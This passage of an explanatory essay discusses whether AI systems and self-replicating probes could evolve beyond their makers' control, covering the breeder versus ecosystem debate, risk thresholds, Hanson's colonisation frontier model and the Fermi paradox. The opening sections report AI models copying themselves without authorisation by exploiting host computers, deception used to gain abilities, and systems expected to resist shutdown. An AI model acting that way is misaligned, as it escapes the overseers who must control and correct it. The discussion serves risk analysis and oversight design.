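Müller and colleagues also argue that deception could lead from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario, whether it evolved or came from training, as Boudry proposes. An AI that can manipulate people might use them to gain new abilities, such as copying itself with inherited changes. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and others in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that a system with them could start to evolve.

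Their remaining argument is for precaution, and it rests on the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The declaration doesn't go that far, since it asks for measures that are cost-effective. But it does support acting before anyone can settle how close the danger is, and Boudry's argument about timing is not a sufficient answer to that point.

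### Who controls the copying

The two sides partly agree. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without supervision and competed for computing power and money, and they expect such systems to resist being switched off. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that a breeder scenario differs from an ecosystem scenario. Which side is right depends on who or what controls which systems get copied.

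If Boudry is right about the present, developers should be able to list the existing copies and permanently delete a variant, and a system that people catch misbehaving should end up with fewer copies. If the ecosystem scenario has begun, some variants will survive their owners' attempts to remove them, or obtain computers that nobody assigned to them.

Much of AI development could fall in between, with people owning the computers while software selects what to keep. Lo and Zhao point out that once a system generates and selects its own improvements, it partly directs its own evolution. Boudry and Friederich had already argued that such evolution would not be blind, since an intelligent system would plan it. That is true, but dogs became docile because people planned their breeding. If dogs had chosen which dogs to breed, however intelligently, we would have no reason to expect the same result.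 Lo and Zhao want outsiders to examine the criteria that self-improving systems use, instead of leaving the systems to judge themselves.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS, complain that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose to examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

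- It can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways of changing them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Something selects among the results, such as a benchmark, sales or success at avoiding detection.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

The simulated markets had inheritance, variation and selection. But the researchers' program did the copying and the agents could only submit answers, so they could not have gone feral. An agent that could also rent computers and start copies of itself on them would have all five properties, even if it were no more intelligent than the simulated agents. Rana and Singh recommend that developers keep records of descent for prompts, memories and model versions, and make release conditional on fixed limits, such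 as a ban on unsupervised self-deployment.

Such records would also show whether a harmful trait was spreading. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends separating the rate of harmful incidents from their total, because a system that does more work has more chances to fail. If the numbers of copies and incidents both grow tenfold, each copy is as safe as before. It is more worrying if a variant that developers are trying to remove makes up a growing share of the copies, because then something other than the developers' choices is determining what gets copied.

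## Competition at the edge of an expanding machine civilisation

Owners can delete a program only if their order reaches it. On Earth, an order arrives in a fraction of a second. If a probe is 50 light years away and receding at half the speed of light, an order sent today will take 100 years to catch up with it. Owners may therefore be unable to act as breeders at the edge of an interstellar expansion, where a machine's success would depend largely on how quickly it reached new material.

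Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argued that what colonists typically want matters little at the frontier as long as they differ enough, because those who are slow, for whatever reason, will have fallen behind it. Before then, astronomers had mostly relied on intuition. Some expected life to fill every niche, while others expected that any civilisation old enough to cross the galaxy would no longer want to.

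### Seeds and oases

In this model, useful resources are concentrated at scattered "oases", such as stars, with almost nothing in between. A "seed" is any craft that can start a colony at an oasis, such as a von Neumann probe. The colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Whoever lands first at an oasis keeps it. Hanson assumes that nobody can reserve an empty one, because he doubts that anyone could enforce such a claim against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonies decide for themselves, and that their values vary from the start or change along the way.

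Each colony chooses how long to wait before launching its seeds, how far to send them, how fast they fly, and how well they withstand dust and radiation, which Hanson calls hardness. Let *x* be the length of one hop, *v* the speed of the seeds and *s* the years a colony waits. The lineage's average speed is again distance over time, *x*/*T*, where *T* now includes the flight as well as the wait: *T* = *s* + *x*/*v*.

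The number of new colonies depends on:

- *R*(*s*), the resources a colony can spend on seeds after *s* years
- *C*, the cost of one seed
- *A*(*bx*), the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the hop, where *b* is smaller for harder seeds

A colony launches *R*/*C* seeds and one in *A* survives. At the very front, where every oasis ahead is still empty, each colony therefore founds

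*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C* × *A*(*bx*))

new colonies on average. The expression *T* − *x*/*v* is just the waiting time *s* again.

### Why only one seed survives

A lineage with *G* below 1 dies out, so the frontier moves at the highest *x*/*T* that any lineage can reach while keeping *G* at 1 or more. At that speed *G* is exactly 1. If each colony founded two others, some descendants could launch a little earlier or fly a little further, found slightly fewer colonies, and still grow in number while pulling ahead to become the new front. This can continue until *G* falls to 1. However many seeds a frontier colony launches, on average one survives to found another colony.

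Hanson leaves *R* and *A* general, but simple choices give actual numbers. Suppose a colony's resources grow with the square of time, *R* = *ks*², as they might if it spread over a surface at a steady pace. Suppose also that seeds run the same risk in every light year, so that *A* = e^(*bx*). Setting *G* to 1 gives the shortest possible wait:

*s* = √(*C*/*k*) × e^(*bx*/2)

Dividing the total time by the distance then gives

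*T*/*x* = 1/*v* + √(*C*/*k*) × e^(*bx*/2) / *x*

The frontier is fastest when this is smallest. Short hops waste time because the colonists stop often, and long hops waste seeds. The best distance is *x* = 2/*b*, where *A* is e², so each colony launches about 7.4 seeds and loses all but one.

Suppose *b* is 0.1 per light year and seeds fly at half the speed of light. Suppose also that a colony needs 10 years to gather the resources for a single seed, so √(*C*/*k*) is 10 years. The frontier then moves fastest with hops of 20 light years. Each colony waits 27 years before launching, the flight takes 40 years, and the frontier moves at about 0.30 times the speed of light. Hops of 10 light years would lower this to 0.27, and hops of 40 light years would lower it to 0.26. In the next table, the hop stays at 20 light years and the wait varies.

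| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Seeds that survive | Speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 27 | 7.4 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 16 | 2.2 | 0.25 |

Colonists who leave after 20 years advance fastest, but a thousand such colonies would dwindle to about two in ten generations. If colonists wait 40 years, their number more than doubles each generation as long as they find empty oases. But they fall steadily behind, and soon the oases ahead of them are occupied.

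### The price of spending on anything else

Suppose a lineage uses part of its resources at every stop on things that help neither growth nor travel, such as art, science or comfortable lives. The best hop length is still 20 light years, but each colony takes longer to gather the resources for its seeds.

| Share spent on other things | Speed (share of light speed) | Light years behind after 1,000 years | Light years behind when the front has gone 100,000 |
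|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.255 | 43 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 0.291 | 6 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.297 | 0.6 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.298 | 0.06 | 20 |

A lineage that diverts half its resources from expansion falls two hops behind within about a thousand years. One that diverts a thousandth falls one hop behind in the time the frontier takes to cross the galaxy. Random delays and lucky landings also put colonies ahead or behind, so such a small handicap could take a very long time to show. In unlimited space, it would eventually determine which lineage held the front. The reachable universe is finite, and much of the later debate is about whether expansion lasts long enough for small handicaps to matter.

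### Hard seeds and a late start

Frontier colonists would devote a great deal of resources to making seeds sturdier. If the risk per light year is constant, doubling a seed's hardness replaces *A* by its square root. Where only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a hop, one in a million would survive with double the hardness, and one in a thousand if the hardness doubled again. A million seeds of double hardness would therefore produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones. The gain is much smaller in the worked example, where losses are light. Over the same 20 light years, a colony would devote up to 2.7 times as many resources to a seed of double hardness as to an ordinary one.

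Hanson also finds that frontier colonists should not launch until growth at their oasis has begun to slow. If a colony's resources kept growing by a fixed percentage a year, and flights had the same risk in every light year, waiting longer would always be better. The extra growth would make up for the losses on a proportionally longer flight, and the colony would have to start again less often.

This also applies to the solar system, to the extent that the first colonists behave like those at the frontier. People who wanted their descendants to win the race would stay at home until economic growth slowed, and so far growth has sped up over the long run. The result assumes that technology no longer changes, which is least plausible when colonisation begins. Hanson lists technological change and attitudes to risk among the things a proper account of the first departures would need to include.

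### Behind the front

Bad luck gradually moves colonies back from the front, and most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind it. Many oases there are already taken. In Hanson's model, colonists respond by staying longer, launching more seeds, trying poorer kinds of oasis and putting more effort into finding out which oases are still free. If the hardness of seeds is fixed, each generation's seeds fly more slowly than the last.

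These colonists don't settle down, however, because they have inherited the preferences of ancestors who raced and care most about regaining ground. They tolerate slow growth only up to a point, so some oases never attract anyone. If launching seeds has used up the best material, whoever remains also wants to leave as soon as possible. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing, and he suggests that such a wave could have passed our region without leaving obvious signs.

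Slower colonists with other preferences could follow and use what the first wave rejected. At any given time, a second wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have reached half as much volume. The lineage that spends half its resources on other things moves at 86 per cent of the frontier's speed, so it could reach 63 per cent of the volume, although the best oases there would be gone. Hanson regards the neglect of slower waves as perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. The gap is also serious for the argument about selfishness, because the model's firmest results concern a thin outer shell, and most colonists would live in the region it encloses.

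### The hardscrapple frontier

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described how people's descendants might live near such a frontier in a million years. "Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries. Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of those descendants, so he was offering a baseline for comparison rather than a prediction about everyone.

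Hanson's colonists work about as hard to survive as wild animals or subsistence farmers, because anyone who devoted more resources to luxuries has fallen behind. Colonies grow as fast as they can and ignore what will be left of the oasis. Colonists accept large risks to individual seeds, because losses average out across the frontier, but they are warier of dangers that could destroy a whole region's seeds at once. He thinks they could still find happiness and nobility.

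Colonists who fall behind will trade a moderate speed for a gamble between a very high speed and a very low one, since only the high speed could return them to the front. Some may also form what Hanson calls threads, long chains of cooperating colonies that stretch back from the frontier. Members of a thread keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads that cooperate better slowly take over more of the front. They would resemble Shulman's superorganisms, since their members cooperate with each other while competing with outsiders.

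None of this follows if a central government can keep every colony to the same standard. According to Hanson, while the home system is growing and innovating quickly, it can send later, richer and better-equipped expeditions to overtake colonists who break the rules, but this becomes harder as its growth slows. Once enough varied colonists are far enough away and moving fast enough, neither threats nor rewards from home can influence the front, so the government would have to establish control before then. Together, his two papers imply that competitive colonists have most reason to leave when growth slows, which is also when the home system begins to lose the ability to catch them.

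The later paper also changes the picture of the interior. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists at an oasis to develop it instead of chasing the front. Selection works against this only weakly, because the lineage gives up so few colonists. Yet those few could fill the region, since they need only hold their own oasis and send seeds to abandoned ones nearby. Long after the wave had passed, a region's character would depend on whatever its first colonists happened to leave behind. Hanson calls these choices somewhat arbitrary because competition at the front does so little to shape them, so the interior need not be ruthless even if the frontier is.

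### Racing first and building later

In 2012, Carl Shulman argued that colonists could make this choice on purpose. He imagined two civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time from neighbouring stars. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Eudaimonians built happy societies at every stop, they would fall behind, as the table above shows. But they could race exactly as the Locusts do until little was left to claim, and build those societies afterwards.

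The only unavoidable handicap is then the instruction to stop racing one day. A probe must already carry a huge amount of data for navigation, manufacturing and its own AI, and Shulman guessed that the extra instruction might add a billionth to it. The rest of the probe could weigh far more than its data, so the instruction might slow the probe by only about one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts covered 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which would matter far less than chance collisions and uneven distances between stars.

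Shulman expected the race to end within some billions of light years, because the universe is expanding and sufficiently distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to reach. Over that distance, a handicap of one part in a trillion would be too small to decide the outcome. In endless space it could be decisive, because after a trillion trillion light years the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead and could surround their rivals. Shulman relied on error correction to keep the goal intact until the race ended.

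He also thought colonists would waste less as the race went on. Locusts left behind the front might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a tiny chance of catching up, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes to advise the leaders. The Eudaimonians would copy such projects early on if they brought a noticeable gain in speed, because faster expansion would give them more to build with later. Near the end, few oases would be left to win, so they would have no reason to burn the last ones. Matching the Locusts' speed would still secure only a share of what is left, because what both sides burned earlier would be lost.

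Hanson largely agreed. He replied that colonists who held much of the early frontier could end up with much of what remained unburned, provided they competed as aggressively as everyone else and used resources for other purposes only at oases too far behind the frontier to affect the race. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient human.

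That is a fair reply if the program stays the same, but it is less convincing if every colony can redesign itself. The planned change of behaviour may be thousands of generations away, and a great many colonies would have the chance to reconsider it. Stopping at the wrong time would also lose a lot of territory. If Eudaimonians and Locusts each hold half the front and the Eudaimonians all stop halfway to the limit, the Eudaimonians keep half of the inner eighth of the volume, or a sixteenth of the whole. If they continue to 90 per cent of the distance, they keep 36 per cent. The safest plan is to let the leading colonies race to the limit while those too far behind to catch up begin to build.

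The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to Locusts in a talk in July 2025. He distinguishes two problems that people often confuse when discussing wasteful races. If both sides want resources for some later purpose, the race harms both, and they have a reason to agree to slow down. Locusts have no such reason, because they want to burn resources. Shulman's Eudaimonians must then rely on copying their rivals' methods, and Carlsmith doubts that this always works. Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster, which anyone who valued the galaxy would hesitate to do. If that made them 1 per cent faster, they would pull ahead by about 10 million light years for every billion travelled. Whether Shulman or Carlsmith is closer to the truth therefore depends on how much speed the extra burning adds.

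### Keeping what the race has won

Racing first and building later also works only if the builders can keep their oases. A reader objected to Shulman that if oases were easy to capture, their owners would have to devote all their resources to weapons, leaving none for happiness. In reply, Shulman pointed to the great distances between stars. He conceded that the need for defence could spoil very slow plans, such as saving a star's energy for trillions of years, but thought the owners could at least use their resources quickly.

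Hanson assumes that defence has the advantage. An invader has to carry everything across interstellar space, while even a moderately developed colony can draw on the industry of its oasis. Conquest would use more resources than it gained. Weapons that destroy an oasis from far away might require fewer resources, but they wouldn't give the attacker those of the oasis. In *Space races*, an analysis of settlement races, Sandberg (2018) adds that defenders could ruin the resources before an invader got them. A rational invader that knew this would not come, unless it wanted something other than resources.

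A threat to burn everything deters an invader who wants to use a star system, but may not deter one who is content to see it burn. No one has tested these claims about war between stars, and Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people assure him that defence would win. One reader of his talk put the chance at perhaps 80 per cent and concluded that leaving Locusts entirely unchecked might lose about a fifth of the future's value. These are guesses, but much of Shulman's optimism depends on whether defence would win. If defence is weak, the contest continues after the land grab, and a lineage that eases off at that point can still lose everything.

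### A few long jumps

Hanson's colonists cross the galaxy in short hops. At 20 light years per hop, crossing 100,000 light years takes 5,000 generations, which is plenty for selection to act. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes an expansion that needs only two or three generations to reach almost every reachable star.

Their plan begins with robots that take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors power more mining, so the work speeds up and takes about 31 years. Electromagnetic guns or similar launchers then use the swarm's power to fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Since the launchers stay behind, each probe needs fuel only to slow down. On arrival, it builds another swarm and fires probes at all the stars in the galaxy at once.

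The payload is a 30-gram self-replicating machine. Armstrong and Sandberg arrive at this figure partly by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh a gram and builds an oak tree that makes more acorns. They also calculate the launch for a 500-tonne machine, slightly heavier than the seed in Freitas's design. The launch times assume that the swarm does nothing else.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest reach today, in billions of light years | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with 30 grams | Launch time with 500 tonnes |
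|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | 8 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | 13 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title apply to probes with fusion engines. Probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed need less launch energy, despite flying faster, because they use antimatter to slow down and so weigh far less.

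The plan conflicts with Hanson's assumption that no seed can travel a million light years reliably. In the worked example, the best hop was 2/*b*, so safer flights mean longer hops. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that, at 99 per cent of light speed, about 31 probes must set out for one to survive the longest trip, some 13 billion light years. That implies a *b* of about one per 4 billion light years and, ignoring the expansion of the universe, a best hop of nearly 8 billion light years. The two models differ more in the danger of flying through almost empty space than in the colonists' motives.

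The danger is uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assumed, it would be hard for probes to get beyond the small group of galaxies around our own. Dust is also much denser inside galaxies than between them, so probes might have to start from a staging post outside the Milky Way. Engineers are also far from being able to make a 30-gram machine that can build an industry from an asteroid.

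If the plan works, though, selection would have very little effect. In the earlier example of a thousand machines, three generations would raise type B's share only from 1 per cent to just under 1.2 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore see no tendency for their colonists to evolve into resource burners, and expect the founders to find such an expansion easier to control. The founders would have to exert that control mainly through what they put into the probes, since orders from home could take billions of years to arrive.

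### How much speed resources can buy

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that the launch was feasible and didn't look for the fastest one. A race between rival groups could change the plan, and Sandberg considers this case in a later analysis. If two groups with mature technology start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources wins because it can send probes of the same mass to the same targets and use its surplus energy to make them faster.

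The poorer group can concentrate on a few targets and reach those first, but a richer rival that sees the plan can do the same, so secrecy is valuable. The poorer group can also collect resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group flies 200 light years at 83 per cent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can manage only 55 per cent and would need 361 years, but if it harvests nearby systems first, it can then fly faster and arrive after 214. To win, it must harvest for at least 7 years but no more than 40, after which the rival is too far ahead. The richer group loses only if it makes the mistake of not claiming the nearby systems itself.

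Rushing to launch first can also be a mistake. A ship that leaves *d* years later at a higher speed still arrives first over a distance *L* if

*d* < *L* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂)

where *v*₁ is the first ship's speed and *v*₂ the second's. For a journey of a billion light years near the speed of light, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the speed by about a billionth of light speed. Groups that expect better technology would therefore do well to wait for it. A weaker group might still try to leave early and in secret, since it would lose an open race between mature rivals.

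Using more resources to launch a probe brings rapidly diminishing gains in speed. Raising its speed from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes 3.5 times the energy and makes it less than 1 per cent faster. Over a billion light years it would still arrive about 9 million years earlier, enough to win a close race. But a probe cannot exceed the speed of light, and dust and radiation would probably limit it to a lower speed. Sandberg calculates that even an extreme launch, with 100 million times the energy of one at 87 per cent of light speed, would need the resources of a region only 464 times as wide as the slower launch would, which is a small part of the reachable universe. He concludes that the pursuit of speed would not by itself consume most of the available resources.

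He allows for two exceptions. Colonists might send huge numbers of probes through a region so dangerous that very few survive. Or two rivals might both have reached the highest possible speed, so that luck decided which arrived first. Each extra probe would then improve a rival's chance of winning, and the competition could absorb almost any amount of resources. This second case resembles Hanson's frontier, where colonies also turn everything they have into seeds and lose nearly all of them.

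Sandberg's conclusion supports Shulman over Carlsmith on the value of burning extra resources, as long as probes can get near the top speed without it. He does not think this makes expansion safe. Distant colonies can soon no longer enforce agreements, so conflict could still waste a great deal if they left without good rules. Sandberg also estimates that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of up to 10³⁰, because the universe is cooling and computation takes less energy at lower temperatures.

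### When selection for speed becomes selection for values

By the Price equation, selection for speed changes colonists' values only if values and speed vary together. Eudaimonians who race exactly like Locusts are equally fit during the race, so selection favours neither. Values affect fitness once they change what colonists do on the way, as when Eudaimonians refuse to burn an inhabited system, pause to consider whether to go on, or devote a tenth of each oasis to good lives.

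Selection does not preserve a goal that makes no difference during the race. If a copy loses the instruction to build a happy world later, it still races just as well and leaves as many descendants as other copies do. The goal survives only if the copying preserves it and nobody edits it out. Carlsmith also sees a steady pressure on agents to value power and growth for their own sake, because those who do will not be tempted to slow down. A very small advantage of this kind could matter over 5,000 generations but would make little difference over three.

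Hanson says his analysis requires enough stability of character between generations, enough generations, and enough variety. Short hops and independent colonies that redesign themselves could meet all three conditions. If so, a lineage that devotes noticeable resources to anything but expansion will disappear from the front, and selection for speed will also favour values that permit nothing but expansion. Colonists with other aims may still hold the interior if defence is easy.

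If probes can travel directly to distant galaxies with their instructions intact, natural selection has no long series of generations to act on. The first launch then matters much more than later competition. Whoever controlled that launch could spread selfish goals as easily as generous ones, even without natural selection.

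## What the lack of visible machine civilisations shows

If self-copying probes can cross the galaxy in a few million years, machines from an older civilisation would have had plenty of time to reach us. The Sun is 4.6 billion years old, and many stars are older. Yet nobody has found an alien probe, or a star or galaxy that engineers have obviously rebuilt. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

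### Tipler's inference

Michael Hart argued in 1975 that the absence of aliens on Earth is itself evidence. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), he thought a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could spread through the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. Frank Tipler strengthened the argument by adding von Neumann's machines. In *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan edition of a 1980 paper, he assumed that any species able to send radio messages between stars has rockets at least as good as ours and has, or will soon have, a self-copying machine of human-level intelligence.

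Such a species doesn't need advanced rockets. With chemical fuel and help from the gravity of Jupiter and the Sun, a probe could leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres per second, or 0.03 per cent of light speed. At that speed, crossing the galaxy would take 300 million years, the upper end of Tipler's range. The lower end, 4 million years, is for probes that travel at a twentieth of light speed and make stops of 100 years. The species could also send a slow probe first and have it build fast ones on arrival. Tipler estimated that starting the project would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

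Tipler concluded that since no self-replicating probes are here, we are the only intelligent species in the galaxy. But the absence of probes is evidence only against species that build them, and some intelligent species may not. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), a later version of the argument, closes this gap by assuming that intelligent life will inevitably expand from its home planet and then never stop. Dick thinks the paradox is serious but does not consider Tipler's conclusion rigorous.

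### Sagan and Newman's reply

Sagan and Newman answered Tipler in 1983 with two claims about how civilisations behave. Hanson quotes the first, that aggressive civilisations do not survive long once they have weapons that could destroy them, so the survivors are peaceful and unlikely to conquer a galaxy. The second is that a prudent civilisation would see the danger of replicating probes, which Sagan and Newman expected to consume everything. *The Berserker Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022) quotes their advice to prevent the construction of such machines "with very high reliability". Sagan and Newman also expected civilisations to destroy any replicating probes they met.

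A single exception, however, could fill the galaxy with probes. If each civilisation independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of never releasing a probe that keeps copying itself, the chance that all of them refrain is 90 per cent for 100 civilisations, but about one in 22,000 for 10,000. The reply therefore works well only if civilisations are few, which is much of what Tipler argued.

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, turned this point into a principle. According to *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of Brin's 1983 paper, diversity will prevail unless something enforces conformity. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) adds that civilisations are also divided internally. Once the technology is good enough, a few people could launch a probe in defiance of a ban.

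A police force could suppress the exceptions, but it would have to reach every star where a rogue probe might settle. Replicating probes would do that with the fewest resources, and the galaxy would then be full of machines after all, though hidden ones.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) estimates how many probes should be in the solar system by now. Wiley assumes that between 100,000 and 10 billion societies have existed in the galaxy, counting colonies separately, and that at least a tenth of them launched probes. Each of these sent one to ten missions, and each mission reached at least a hundredth of the stars. Multiplying the lowest values gives 100 probes, and multiplying the highest gives 100 billion. Wiley calls the result absurd. Either at least one of the inputs is wrong or the probes are well hidden. The number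 of societies is an obvious candidate for error because nobody has observed any but ours.

Sagan also objected that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence" (quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*). Whether that holds depends on how likely we would have been to find evidence if the machines existed. Seeing no machines is strong evidence against ones that dismantle stars, but very weak evidence against a dormant probe a few metres wide.

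### Deadly probes

Brin thought one paranoid civilisation in 10,000 might be enough to explain the silence. It would arm its self-copying probes with bombs and send them towards any unfamiliar radio signal. Once the probes had spread, other civilisations would die soon after they discovered radio, and the galaxy would stay quiet. Science Frontiers quotes Brin's conclusion that only two of the proposed explanations fully fit both the observations and the diversity of civilisations: deadly probes and "ecological holocaust", in which colonists ruin the worlds they settle.

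No probe has attacked Earth in about a century of broadcasting. That is some evidence against armed probes in the solar system, which would have picked up our signals within hours or days. We can infer little from it about probes further away. A probe ten light years away would have received 1951 television broadcasts in 1961 and, travelling at a tenth of light speed, would reach Earth in about 2061.

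Evolution is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. The probes must guard the galaxy for hundreds of millions of years while leaving its asteroids largely alone, since ours appear untouched, as Brin notes in *Xenology*. A variant that stopped guarding and turned asteroids into copies of itself would leave more descendants. Deadly probes therefore explain the silence only if something, such as very accurate copying, keeps such variants from spreading. Their existence would be evidence that designers can stop machines from evolving into unrestrained replicators.

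### Probes that wear out over generations

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), the biologist Axel Kowald suggests instead that copying is too inaccurate for probes to get far. Unlike Eigen's error catastrophe, his can happen even if the description never changes. In the earlier example, a machine with a bent arm had offspring with straight arms. Kowald points out that such a machine may also cut and weld less accurately, so its offspring start with worse tools and build worse machines in turn. Cells face the same problem, because ribosomes make the proteins of new ribosomes. Errors settle at a steady level if ribosomes are accurate enough, but below a critical accuracy they accumulate until the cell can no longer make proteins.

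Kowald illustrates this with a simple model. After *n* generations a probe's working condition is

*S* = *q*ⁿ

where *q* is the share of its condition that each generation keeps. The time it needs to build a copy is

*T* = 425 / (*S* − 0.1) years

so copying slows as the probes get worse and stops when *S* falls to 0.1. Kowald sets *q* at 0.95, which makes the first copying time 500 years. Stars are five light years apart and the probes fly at a hundredth of light speed. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000, and they never get beyond 225.

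The distance depends almost entirely on *q*, for which there is no measurement. With the other assumptions unchanged, smaller losses give:

| Condition lost per generation | Generations before copying stops | Greatest distance in light years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 |
| 1% | 229 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 |

A loss of one part in 10,000 would thus let the probes cross the galaxy. Engineers could also stop errors from accumulating by having each probe check its tools against a physical standard, such as a wavelength of light.

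Kowald accepts that such a probe is possible but argues that nobody would want one. Greater accuracy takes more time and equipment, and designers who live for at most a few thousand years have little interest in results from 40,000 years ahead. This is a reasonable account of most designers, but the argument again fails if there is one exception, such as a civilisation of machines that do not age. It also leaves out selection among the probes. If some lineages happened to copy more accurately, they would still be spreading after the rest had stopped.

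### Predators among the probes

Another proposal, from Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand, is that some probes mutate and start to consume others for parts. Forgan tested it with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. For a single star system, with *R* prey and *P* predators, the equations are

d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *dRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *ePR* − *mP*

Here *K* is the number of prey the system can support, *b* is their growth rate and *d* is the rate at which predators destroy them. Predators multiply at a rate *e* when they find prey and die at a rate *m*. The two populations settle where neither changes, which requires *R* = *m*/*e*. With one set of Forgan's values, a system that could support 20,000 prey ends up with 1,000, along with about 430 predators.

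Forgan then modelled probes travelling between 500 stars. In some runs the populations stabilised and in others they kept rising and falling, but large numbers of prey survived. He concluded that predators don't solve the paradox. The number of surviving prey is less certain than this suggests, because it depends on rates he had to choose. If predators multiplied a thousand times faster on the same prey, only about one prey probe per star would remain.

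Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, give a better reason for the same conclusion. A predatory probe can mine asteroids when it has no prey, whereas a fox without rabbits starves. When the model includes this difference, predators increase whether or not they find prey. The original probes increase only while the number of predators is below a fixed limit, so they die out and the predators replace them. The total number of probes still grows, either exponentially or until the material runs out.

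Wiley adds that predators would have trouble catching the leading probes, which move away from home as fast as they can. A predator that stops to copy itself loses as much time as its prey does, so the first probes to reach a new region would usually arrive ahead of any predators.

Predation thus affects which machines fill the galaxy more than whether they fill it. Chen and colleagues' model is also a small example of selection for selfish behaviour, since the successful type destroys the machines it came from. The model assumes that such mutants arise, which accurate copying could prevent. Chen and colleagues advise designers who want their probes to spread not to install a code that disables mutants, because a faulty code might produce predators that eat only the original probes, and the whole population would then stop growing. Designers who feared mutants would have good reason to ignore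 this advice.

### A frontier that has moved on

The wave of colonists in Hanson's model could have passed the solar system long ago and left it quiet, because the few stragglers, eager to catch up, would have had little interest in contacting us or starting large, slow projects. The model also makes predictions astronomers could check. We should see a wall of colonisation somewhere, perhaps very far away. The resources that allow the fastest growth should be scarcer than we would expect from natural processes, and there might be waste where they used to be. Hanson adds that such colonists would have no obvious reason to hide.

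Brin's "ecological holocaust" is similar. He expected a "nucleus of selfishness" to expand faster than more careful colonists and leave ruined worlds behind, much as the settlers of Easter Island destroyed their forests. He wondered whether alien settlers had contributed to the extinction of the dinosaurs, but put that idea near the bottom of his list.

Both explanations require the region to stay empty, even though slower colonists would have had hundreds of millions of years to arrive. Any explanation of the silence must therefore account for why nobody followed.

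### Grabby aliens

Hanson later asked instead how far apart expanding civilisations must be if we can't see any. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at the same speed as other grabby civilisations, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. No new grabby civilisation can begin inside its territory.

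One of the model's three parameters describes how the chance of advanced life grows with time. If evolution must pass *n* "hard steps", each of which usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. To estimate *n*, Hanson and colleagues use the fact that hard steps completed in time tend to be evenly spaced. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, suggesting 3.9 steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, suggesting 12.5. They use six as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

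Humans look surprisingly early. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear later, on older planets. Grabby civilisations would explain why humans appeared so early. If these civilisations will soon occupy the universe, species like ours can only arise before they do.

The second parameter is how often grabby civilisations begin. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today as a typical date for one to begin. They argue that this works even if our descendants never expand, just as you can judge a planet's gravity by how high you could jump, without jumping.

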